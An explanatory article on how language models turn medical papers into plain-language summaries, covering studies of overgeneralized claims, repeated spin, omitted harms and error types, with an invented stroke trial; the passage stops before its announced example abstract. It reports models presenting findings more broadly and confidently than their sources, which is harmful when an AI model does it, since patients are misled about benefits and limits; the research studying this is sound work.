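# Plain-language rewrites of medical research by language models: errors, omissions and keeping the original in view

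## Medical papers, plain language summaries and language models

A plain language summary is a short account of a medical study, or of a review of many studies, for people without medical training. Medical journals began to print them in the 1990s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them in seconds from a paper or its abstract, the short overview at the start of the paper. These summaries usually read well, but they may make a finding sound broader than the researchers did, omit its limits or add something the researchers never reported. Below, *source* means the paper or abstract being summarized, and *lay reader* means someone without medical or research training, such as a patient or carer.

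### Why patients turn to papers

Many patients read medical research. *The value of a healthy relationship*, a 2017 article, reports a survey by Inspire, an American company that hosts online communities for people with particular diseases. Inspire asked members where they looked for health information, and 53% named medical and scientific articles, behind websites about their condition (77%) and search engines (74%). People who join such communities are probably keener than most patients to read research. One participant in *The Stakes Are Higher*, a 2022 study of patients and carers living with the inherited disease cystic fibrosis, wanted to know whether the effects of treatment depended on a person's mutation. Newspaper articles repeated the same few things and didn't cover this question. Medical papers did, but the participant found them discouraging.

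Price is one obstacle to reading medical papers. In *Access to Information Cited in National Organization for Rare Disorders Reports*, Fu, Ling and colleagues (2025) looked up 3,506 sources that an American patient organisation cites in its guides to rare diseases. Half were free to read, 39% cost money, at a median of $32 each, and the rest were not online. About 80% of the journal papers from 2021 onwards were free, compared with 30% of those from before 2001.

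Making papers free does not make them easier to read. In a 2022 survey, *How do people use and view infographics*, 35% of respondents outside research said they were unsure how to judge a study's quality, about twice the share among people in research. In *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research*, one participant avoided the raw science because "it's way over my head". Others could follow the text but found it dull and wanted only the basic facts.

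### What a finding consists of

A medical finding is hard to interpret without its details. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people aged 50 to 70 who have high blood pressure and have never had a stroke. They randomly assign 1,000 to take a new pill and 1,000 to take a placebo, a dummy pill with no active drug, so that the two groups start out roughly alike. Over two years, 20 people in the placebo group and 10 in the pill group have a stroke. A headline such as "The pill halves the risk of stroke" would leave out most of the details in the table below.

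| Part of the finding | In the invented trial | Without it, a reader may suppose that |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 50 to 70 with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke | the pill works for everyone |
| Comparison | A placebo | it beats the drugs that doctors already prescribe |
| Outcome | Stroke | it also prevents heart attacks or early death |
| Duration | Two years | the benefit lasts for life |
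| Size of effect | 1 person in 100 has a stroke instead of 2 | most people who take it benefit |
| Uncertainty | The data fit anything from a cut of three quarters to a slight rise | the figure is exact |
| Harms | 3 in 100 faint on the pill, 1 in 100 on the placebo | the pill has no drawbacks |
| Limitations | One participant in ten stopped coming to check-ups | the researchers know of every stroke |

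The uncertainty comes from the small number of strokes. Statisticians express it as a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Here the 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from about 0.24 to 1.06, where 1 means no difference. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, it would run from 0.39 to 0.63, and the claim that the pill prevents strokes would be much better supported.

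Researchers are supposed to report nearly all of this. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that the report of a randomised trial should include, such as who could take part, what the comparison was, how the researchers assessed harms and what limits the result. It also cites extensive evidence that many trial reports are incomplete, and a rewrite cannot restore details that the original lacks.

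Two correct numbers can describe the size of an effect. The *relative* risk reduction is the difference between the risks divided by the starting risk, here (2 − 1) / 2, or 50%. The *absolute* risk reduction is the difference itself, 1 person in 100, so 100 people would have to take the pill for two years for one of them to avoid a stroke. If the risk had fallen from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, the relative reduction would still be 50%, but ten people in every 100 would benefit. A reader who knows only the relative figure cannot tell these cases apart. Mixing the two kinds of number also misleads. If a writer says that the pill "halves" strokes and makes fainting "2 percentage points" more common, the benefit sounds larger than the harm, although among 100 people taking the pill, one fewer would have a stroke and two more would faint.

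In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of presenting risk in a live BBC News story in March 2019. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms was linked to a 50% lower chance of mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. Others read that 9 in 100 frequent mushroom eaters had the diagnosis, against 19 in 100 people who rarely ate them. The analysis included 1,093 readers. Those given only the relative figure had to guess the absolute risks, and their median guesses were close, at 9 in 100 for frequent eaters and 17 in 100 for people who rarely ate mushrooms. Individual guesses varied widely, though. For the higher risk, the typical guess was off by 11 people in 100, while the typical reader of the absolute version recalled the figure exactly. The comparison is a little unequal,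 since one group had to estimate and the other only had to remember, but readers given only a relative figure in the news also have to estimate. The two groups found the story equally easy to understand.

The way a benefit is expressed can also change patients' decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study that used hypothetical scenarios. In that study, 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, and 15% when they saw the same benefit in absolute terms.

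Papers themselves often supply only the relative figure. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, an article from 2017, cites a review of 344 papers on health inequalities in which 88% of the abstracts that gave any measure of effect gave only a relative one. It also cites an analysis of 72 trials without a statistically significant main result. Of these, 40% contained some "spin", presenting the study more favourably than its results warranted. Spin was common in the abstract, the part that most people read.

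Even a complete and candid report of one trial can't rule out that another team, with other patients, would find a smaller effect or none. In a systematic review, researchers therefore search by a stated method for every study on a question, judge how well each was done and, where the studies are similar enough, pool their numbers. They then rate how certain the combined evidence is. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) advises writing that a treatment "reduces" an outcome when the evidence is of high certainty, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low, so an editor who cuts "may" presents low-certainty evidence as high-certainty.

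### Summaries that people write

The guidance just quoted belongs to Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care and publishes a plain language summary with each. Its template allows up to 850 words and covers the number of people studied, the length of the studies, unwanted effects, the limits of the evidence and the date of the search. Cochrane asks writers to leave out confidence intervals and give results as counts where they can. For example, of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to stop smoking, 10 might succeed, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement or e-cigarettes without nicotine. In the current Cochrane handbook, *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) adds that readers of the summary should come away with the same overall understanding of the conclusions as readers of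 the full text.

*Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reprints passages from the abstract and plain-language summary of one Cochrane review. According to the abstract, very small newborns on high-volume milk feeds gained 6.20 grams more per kilogram of body weight per day, with a confidence interval from 2.71 to 9.69. The review found no increase in feeding problems or in a serious bowel disease, but the confidence intervals were wide. In the plain version, the human writers state that the babies "gain weight more quickly" but leave out the amount. They also report no evidence of feeding or gut problems, "but this finding is not certain".

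Outside Cochrane, practice varies. Gainey, McCaffery and Muscat (2026), in *What do editors of medical journals think about opportunities and barriers*, report that only 27 of 526 journals in their earlier survey published plain language summaries, mostly as an option for authors. Companies that run drug trials also write them, partly because European Union law now requires it. At the drug company Takeda, a transparency team drafts the summary from the technical report, and medical, statistical and legal staff review it, according to *Optimizing Development of Plain Language Summaries of Clinical Trial Results* (Doralt, Keohane and colleagues, 2026). The summary concentrates on the trial's main outcome and on side effects, and staff asked for a line telling patients not to base treatment decisions on a single trial. In *An Open Pharma Vision for company-sponsored biomedical research publications*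 (2026), Open Pharma, a group concerned with how drug companies publish research, repeats its call for a peer-reviewed plain language summary in every company research paper.

How plain are the results? Lang, King and colleagues (2025), in *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research*, scored 1,241 summaries of work funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the largest public funder of clinical research in the United Kingdom. They used the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

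score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score of 60 or more counts as plain English. The average was 39, which suits a university student, and 35 summaries (2.8%) reached 60. A second program, which counts words that rarely appear on BBC websites, rated 21.7% of the summaries as low enough in jargon for a general audience. Neither score improved between 2014 and 2022. Lang and colleagues add that no summary suited the average British reading age of 9, but that benchmark is doubtful. It began as a remark at a meeting, and Pitcher and colleagues cite the same national survey as showing that 84% of people in the UK read at the level of an 11-year-old or above.

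Such formulas are crude. A good score is no evidence that a text is accurate, since "The pill prevents strokes" and "The pill causes strokes" get identical Flesch scores. The jargon counter doesn't flag "confidence interval" because both words are fairly common on their own. Devaraj and colleagues found that Cochrane's plain summaries scored only a grade and a half below its abstracts on a related formula (12.9 against 14.4 years of schooling), although the summaries seemed clearly easier to them. A poor score is still a reason to suspect that lay readers will struggle.

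Checks on content are therefore more informative, and they also show that the quality of human-written summaries is uneven. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,738 Cochrane summaries from 2013 to 2015 with the organisation's own standards and found that none met them all. Among summaries of reviews that had found any studies, 15% described the population and 56% addressed the quality of the studies. Cochrane's current template is later than that sample and may have helped. *Conclusiveness, readability and textual characteristics of plain language summaries* (Bralić, Mijatović and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier on 8,474 Cochrane summaries, which judged the conclusion unclear in 62%. Some of those conclusions may be unclear because the evidence was inconclusive.

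The editors whom Gainey and colleagues interviewed said that plain language summaries are uneven because authors write them last, often by pasting in the abstract's conclusion, and peer reviewers seldom look at them. Many of the editors liked the idea of having a language model write the first draft, provided that a person checked it.

### How a language model rewrites a paper

A person gets such a draft by giving the model a source and an instruction. Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues (2025) print their instruction in full in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*. They gave the model the title, keywords and abstract of each of 204 papers and asked for one paragraph of at most 150 words covering the study's purpose, methods, key findings and practical importance. A longer version of the prompt also asked for a sixth-grade reading level and the highest possible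 reading-ease score. Summaries from the longer prompt had a median reading-ease score of 47, against 20 for the authors' own summaries, and two clinicians generally rated them as accurate against the abstracts. But neither prompt mentioned harms, uncertainty or limitations, and the model never had the body of the paper. If an abstract contained spin, an accurate rewrite would have repeated it.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the instruction, the source and whatever it has written so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. Devaraj and colleagues, who trained an early model on Cochrane texts, used a common method of picking tokens, which is to discard the least likely ones, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and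 draw a token at random.

Suppose the source reads "the pill may reduce strokes" and the model has written "The pill". It might give "reduces" a probability of 0.50, "may" 0.30 and "lowers" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of other tokens. If the other tokens are excluded, the three probabilities become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The model then leaves out "may" at this point in about two draws out of three. All three choices lead to good English, but "reduces" and "lowers" are likely to turn a tentative result into a firm one.

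Those probabilities come from training on a vast amount of text, which makes the prose fluent but does not ensure that it is faithful to a particular source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) traced the problem to how developers trained the summarisation systems of the time. They rewarded a system for giving high probability to each word of a human-written summary, which does not necessarily reward it for keeping to the source. Human summaries also stray from their sources. Devaraj and colleagues noticed that Cochrane's plain-language summaries sometimes contain information that the abstract lacks, so a model trained on such pairs of abstracts and summaries learns to add things. Developers now train models in other ways too, including on following instructions, but the models still write token by token, and a fluent sentence is not evidence that any person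 or program has checked it against the source.

Researchers often call a model's errors "hallucinations", a word that covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality. A statement in a summary is *faithful* if the source supports it, and *factual* if it is true by wider medical knowledge, regardless of the source. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summarising models, includes a passage in which water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the same distinction to names and other specific details that a model adds to a summary, some of which are correct.

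A summary of the invented stroke trial might add that high blood pressure damages blood vessels, which is true and probably useful even if the paper never mentions it. It might also faithfully repeat a claim in the paper that later trials overturn. A lay reader who has the paper has some chance of catching an unfaithful sentence by looking for the passage it should rest on, but needs evidence from outside the paper to catch a faithful sentence that is false.

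## How a rewrite makes a finding sound broader

A summary overgeneralizes when it applies a result to more people, a longer period or a wider range of circumstances than the source does. This makes it unfaithful to the source even if every number is right. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts and found that most of the models broadened the findings. How much this matters to patients is less clear, because the study counts slight changes of wording together with serious ones and its models are now old.

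### Three shifts in wording

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of change. In one, a claim about a particular group or number of people becomes a *generic*, a claim about a whole class with no "some", "most" or "75%" in it. Generics are vague. For example, "children like sweets" could refer to some children, most or all. One source text reported a trial in people getting a new hip or knee because of osteoarthritis, in which aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, and left out the 90 days and the osteoarthritis.

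A change of tense can also broaden a claim. "The drug lowered blood pressure" describes what happened to the participants, while "the drug lowers blood pressure" sounds like a general fact. In a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the summary also presents an association as a cause, which is arguably worse because women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that protect them.

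Finally, a rewrite can make a description sound like a recommendation. Researchers reported that a procedure to reroute blood in legs with severely blocked arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had run out of conventional options. In a rewrite by the chatbot DeepSeek, this became "a safe and effective treatment option". A patient could easily take that as advice, even though it contains no instruction.

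The older models, at least, introduced recommendations less often than generics or the present tense. Given a simple request to summarize each of 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries, the present tense in 41 and recommendations in 5.

### What happened to the dulaglutide trial

All three shifts arguably occur in one sentence about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares the conclusion of a trial in young people with LLaMA 3.3's version, which Peters and Chin-Yee use as their main example.

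| Conclusion in the abstract | LLaMA 3.3's summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "at a once-weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg" | – | No doses |
| "was superior to placebo" | "is an effective and safe treatment option" | Present tense, no comparison, and "safe" is new |
| "in improving glycaemic control" | "for improving glycaemic control" | None |
| "through 26 weeks" | – | No time limit |
| "among youths with type 2 diabetes" | "in youths with type 2 diabetes" | None |
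| "with or without metformin or basal insulin" | – | No mention of other diabetes treatment |
| "without an effect on BMI" | – | No mention of what the drug failed to change |

The least serious omissions are "with or without metformin or basal insulin", which hardly narrows the claim, and the exact doses, which few patients would miss. Omitting the placebo comparison matters more, because a parent who reads "effective treatment option" could think the drug works better than the medicines their child already takes. Omitting the 26 weeks matters too, because type 2 diabetes usually lasts for many years. So does omitting the result for body mass index (BMI), which is weight adjusted for height. Some related drugs are popular for weight loss, and a reader who knows this might expect the same of dulaglutide unless the summary rules it out. Nothing in the conclusion corresponds to "safe", although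 the model may have based the word on another part of the abstract.

A plain-language version can avoid all of this: "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide once a week controlled their blood sugar better than those who took a placebo. The drug did not change their body mass index." This is longer than LLaMA's sentence but no harder to read.

### Results for ten models

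Peters and Chin-Yee chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2 in January 2024, and tested six newer models in March 2025. The source texts were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical papers. In some prompts, the researchers asked only for a summary. In others, they told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research, or told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

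Two experts then marked whether each text contained a general conclusion, meaning a generic, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know which summaries came from models, repeated the task for 100 texts, and Peters and Chin-Yee report close agreement. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a general conclusion, but only 20 of those came from the medical journals. The table below gives the number of general conclusions in each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. A perfectly faithful model would score 20. A dash means the researchers did not try that prompt.

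| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Most of the changes made the findings broader. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 2, while ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3.

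Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. They also recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That advice is safer for Claude 2, which had 19 general conclusions, than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40. ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, yet they count it among the models that overgeneralized. Under the stricter significance threshold they set for this analysis in their methods section, the increase over the abstracts would not be significant for either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or ChatGPT-4.5.

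Most of the models drew general conclusions more often when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek went from 46 general conclusions to 87, and LLaMA 3.3, which had little room to get worse, rose from 89 to 93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to improve, from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt had no consistent effect.

The researchers also varied *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely one. In 400 summaries at that setting, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, which many people assume is roughly ChatGPT's usual setting. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

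Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full papers with summaries by experts, who had already covered the same 100 papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the papers themselves. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times those for the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA model.

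### Why an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean "five times as likely"

The odds of something are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't. Among the medical abstracts, 20% had a general conclusion, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. Among LLaMA 3.3's summaries with the simple prompt, 89% did, so the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32. But the summaries' share was only about four and a half times the abstracts' share, and even if every summary had a general conclusion, it would be only five times as high.

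Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency to generalize was 39 times as great in LLaMA 3.3. That figure is also an odds ratio, but it differs from 32 because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for the prompt, the temperature and other factors.

The figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, so the models' share of summaries with a general conclusion was less than 4.85 times the experts' share. If the experts' share was 20%, the models' would be about 55%, or 2.7 times as high. If the experts' share was 40%, the models' would be about 76%, or 1.9 times as high. The gap is large in either case. Likewise, the accuracy prompt's odds ratio of 1.90 would mean a rise in a model's share from 50% to about 66%, rather than to nearly 100%.

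Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The fivefold claim is wrong, but it matches the paper's own abstract, which says "nearly five times more likely". The human writer also overgeneralized the comparison with experts, which covered 600 of the summaries and none from Llama.

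### Broader than the source or broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the wording of the source, and they say they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. A drug that worked in a good trial may well work in general. Their test also flags cautious sentences. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which counts as broadening because the verb moved from the past tense to the present. By the same rule, the wording that Cochrane recommends for its own plain language summaries, such as "probably reduces", would count as a general conclusion, though the present tense is often fair for a review that pools many trials.

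The test also misses some broadening. "The drug was effective" is in the past tense, so it would count as a restricted conclusion even if the writer had left out the placebo, the 26 weeks and the patients' age. The percentages therefore measure certain habits of phrasing and could overstate or understate how often a summary would mislead someone.

Grawitch takes the criticism further in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that researchers routinely go well beyond them in the discussion section, where they explain what their results might mean. Readers expect some of that explanation in a summary too, so part of what the study counts as bias may reflect the different purposes of abstracts and summaries. The objection has force where only the tense has changed, but it is weaker for the dulaglutide sentence. Researchers who extend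 a finding in a discussion section normally give reasons that readers can weigh, whereas LLaMA's sentence gives none and doesn't indicate that it goes further than the trial did.

Grawitch also points out that *NEJM Journal Watch* is an unusual benchmark, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that university press offices, for example, might exaggerate more than its writers do. The study did not include the most useful comparison for patients, which would be with plain language summaries written by people, though these are also uneven.

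### How lay readers, scientists and models take a general claim

Broad wording does harm only if readers take it broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of..."), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The team also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

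Laypeople interpreted the generics more broadly than specialists did. Psychologists rated their breadth 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. Both models rated them broader than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics a full point more credible than laypeople did. A model's rating is not evidence of belief, and some of the high ratings may be right, since DeepSeek often cited other research in support of the finding. The lay group was fairly well educated, and everyone saw the sentences without context.

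Psychologists gave the past-tense versions much lower ratings, but laypeople still thought they applied widely, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.32 to about 0.8 points. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found something similar with real news headlines. Readers rated "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" and "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" as equally general and important. Only "helps *some* teens" lowered the ratings, and the drop was small.

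These results weaken the case for one remedy proposed in the 2025 study, that developers make chatbots report findings in the past tense. That would improve a model's score on the test but do little for people who read its summaries. Naming the group, the comparison and the duration looks more promising because it tells readers the limits of the finding, although neither experiment tested this.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time and described it as "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched those of the humans.

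### Why models broaden claims

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to overgeneralize from human authors, who also tend to draw conclusions that are too broad. The 2025 study gives this some support, since 88 of its 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained a general conclusion. The psychologist Jasmine DeJesus reports in *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus 2020) that generics are common in psychology papers and that readers judge them more important than specific claims. But training text can't be the whole explanation. Peters notes in the Utrecht article that many of the originals did not overgeneralize, while their summaries did.

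Human feedback may add to this overgeneralization. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds confident and useful to one full of conditions. The model then produces confident answers more often. ChatGPT-5's stated preference for generics fits this account, although a model's explanation of its own choices is poor evidence of what caused them. Peters and Chin-Yee add that ChatGPT-4.5, which generalized less than most of the newer models, was still a "research preview" when they tested it, so developers may have tuned it less. However, this is only one model, and they had no access to details of how any company trained its systems.

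Their explanation for the accuracy prompt is even more speculative. People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, and Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether telling a model to avoid inaccuracies has a similar effect. A simpler explanation is that the instruction doesn't cover scope, so a model can treat "dulaglutide is effective" as accurate. This would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made things worse.

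### Exaggeration that starts in the abstract

So far the abstract has been the standard, but many abstracts contain spin, which makes results look better than they are. A summary that repeats the spin would pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested this with 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had a statistically significant main result, but each abstract made the treatment sound beneficial. Researchers in an earlier study had written a neutral version of each. One of the trials compared two breast cancer drugs and found almost no difference in how fast the disease progressed (the ratio of the two rates was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14). In the original abstract, the newer treatment was "at least as effective" and some results were "slightly favoring" it, whereas in the neutral version it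 "was not more effective".

Yun and colleagues had 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier, summarize both versions at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then read only the summaries and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstract got higher ratings, by 2.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 from GPT-4o mini and 4.3 from OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The gap depended far more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it, so no model stood out as good at removing spin when summarizing.

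These figures probably exaggerate the effect on people. Spin raised ratings by only 0.71 points among doctors and cancer researchers who read the abstracts themselves, whereas the 22 models' ratings of the same abstracts rose by 3.38 points on average. No lay readers gave ratings. The gaps were also smaller, between 0.8 and 1.7 points, for summaries of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, though GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of those. Spin raised ratings in all of these comparisons, but it remains unclear whether the models made the spin worse.

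Several models could identify spin when asked about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the cancer abstracts correctly, but the average for all the models was 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Telling a model to look for spin before it judged the treatment cut the gap between its ratings of the two versions from 3.38 points to 1.14. Yun and colleagues tested this only on ratings of abstracts, not on plain language summaries, and it helped less in the other medical fields.

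How much of the source the model receives also matters. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, whether 250 cancer trials had achieved their main aim. o1 classified ten unsuccessful trials as successful when it had only the conclusion of the abstract, but not when it had the whole abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusion did not mention the main outcome. In two others, it correctly named the better treatment but did not make clear that this was the old one. A patient who pastes only the last lines of an abstract into a chatbot risks getting the same kind of error.

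### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on their 2025 paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch describes this as an informal check on one paper. Three larger studies from 2026 examined related problems, with mixed results.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether rewriting a claim changes how certain it sounds. Five models, including gpt-5.4-nano and a version of Claude 4.5, rewrote single sentences, and another model judged which version was more certain. When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, 38% to 64% of the rewrites differed in certainty from the original. When they reported it as *The New York Times* might, 44% to 75% did. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often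 as they lowered it. Simplifying sentences from X-ray reports for patients changed certainty less often, in 13% to 27% of cases. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences is more certain, so these percentages are approximate.

In this study, always choosing the most likely token made the problem worse, which conflicts with the 2025 advice to set the temperature to 0. In the earlier stroke example, "reduces" was a more likely next token than "may", so the model would always write "reduces" at temperature 0 but would sometimes write "may" with some randomness. If "may" were the most likely token, temperature 0 would always preserve it. Temperature 0 makes a model more consistent, and whether that helps depends on what the model was most likely to write.

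Asking for accuracy may have the opposite effect in some newer models. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When told only to polish the text, GPT-6-astra added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had. When told to write a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added many and sometimes withdrew the authors' claims. Two doctoral students compared a sample of these changes with the full papers. They found that most of the withdrawn claims had been overstated, but that most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. In a small test, people found the revised paragraphs harder to read. Revising computer science papers is very different from summarizing a drug trial for patients, but the results suggest that a prompt that led ChatGPT-4o to make bolder claims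 in 2025 could make its successors too cautious.

More capable models still overstate research. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave six leading models research questions that nobody had answered. When asked directly, GPT-6-astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear, and those answers tended to overstate what related papers had established. Like the models that could identify spin but still repeated it, these models caught most of their overstatements when a separate prompt had them check the full papers. When Zyskind built the answers from those separate judgements and checks, 95% of GPT-6-astra's answers plainly called the question open, up from 8%.

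## What a rewrite leaves out and what it adds

A rewrite that keeps the scope of a finding may still omit a side effect or add a wrong explanation. In recent studies, specialists who compared generated summaries with their sources found few invented claims. Omissions seem to be more common, and they are harder to judge because every summary must leave something out.

### Kinds of error

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) sorted errors into three kinds in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*. A *deletion* removes information, an *insertion* adds information not in the original, and a *substitution* changes information, such as turning 100 cats into 200. They graded each from 0 (trivial or absent) to 2 (the main idea is lost). The categories can overlap. In one of their medical examples, the original reported "no difference" in complication rates, but a model wrote that there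 was "not enough evidence" to tell. They count this as an insertion, though it also replaces one conclusion with another.

They tested systems that are long obsolete, but they also examined news stories that professional editors had simplified. In the simplest versions, 43% of sentences had lost their main idea. Sentences that had lost their main idea were on average half as long as the originals, while those with no real loss were about the same length. The 43% probably overstates what readers missed, because the raters saw one sentence at a time and editors sometimes move information into the next sentence.

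Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed list of 11 errors in *PERCS*, a collection of medical summaries for readers with different levels of knowledge.

| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect definition | Explaining wrongly what insulin does | Medical knowledge |
| Incorrect synonym | "Painkillers" for anti-inflammatory drugs | Medical knowledge |
| Incorrect background | Calling a rare disease common | Medical knowledge |
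| Contradiction | "No effect" when the drug reduced symptoms | The abstract |
| Omission | No mention of notable side effects | The abstract |
| Jumping to conclusions | "Proven cure" for "may help" | The abstract |
| Misinterpretation | "FDA approved" for "FDA allowed" | The abstract |
| Wrong name or number | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | The abstract |
| Hallucination | An unrelated drug or disease | The abstract and medical knowledge |
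| Poor structure | Results under the heading "Background" | The summary |
| Wrong level for the reader | Jargon in a summary for laypeople | The summary and its intended reader |

Two practising physicians used this list to correct 2,000 drafts by GPT-4, four for each of 500 abstracts. After training together, they agreed almost perfectly about the errors in a sample of 420 sentences. Salvi and colleagues do not report how often each error occurred, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how likely it is. Other raters later gave the lay summaries nearly full marks, but the physicians had already corrected them.

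### Two rewrites of an invented abstract

Suppose the invented stroke trial had the following abstract, which is also invented. Hypertension is high blood pressure, and syncope is fainting.

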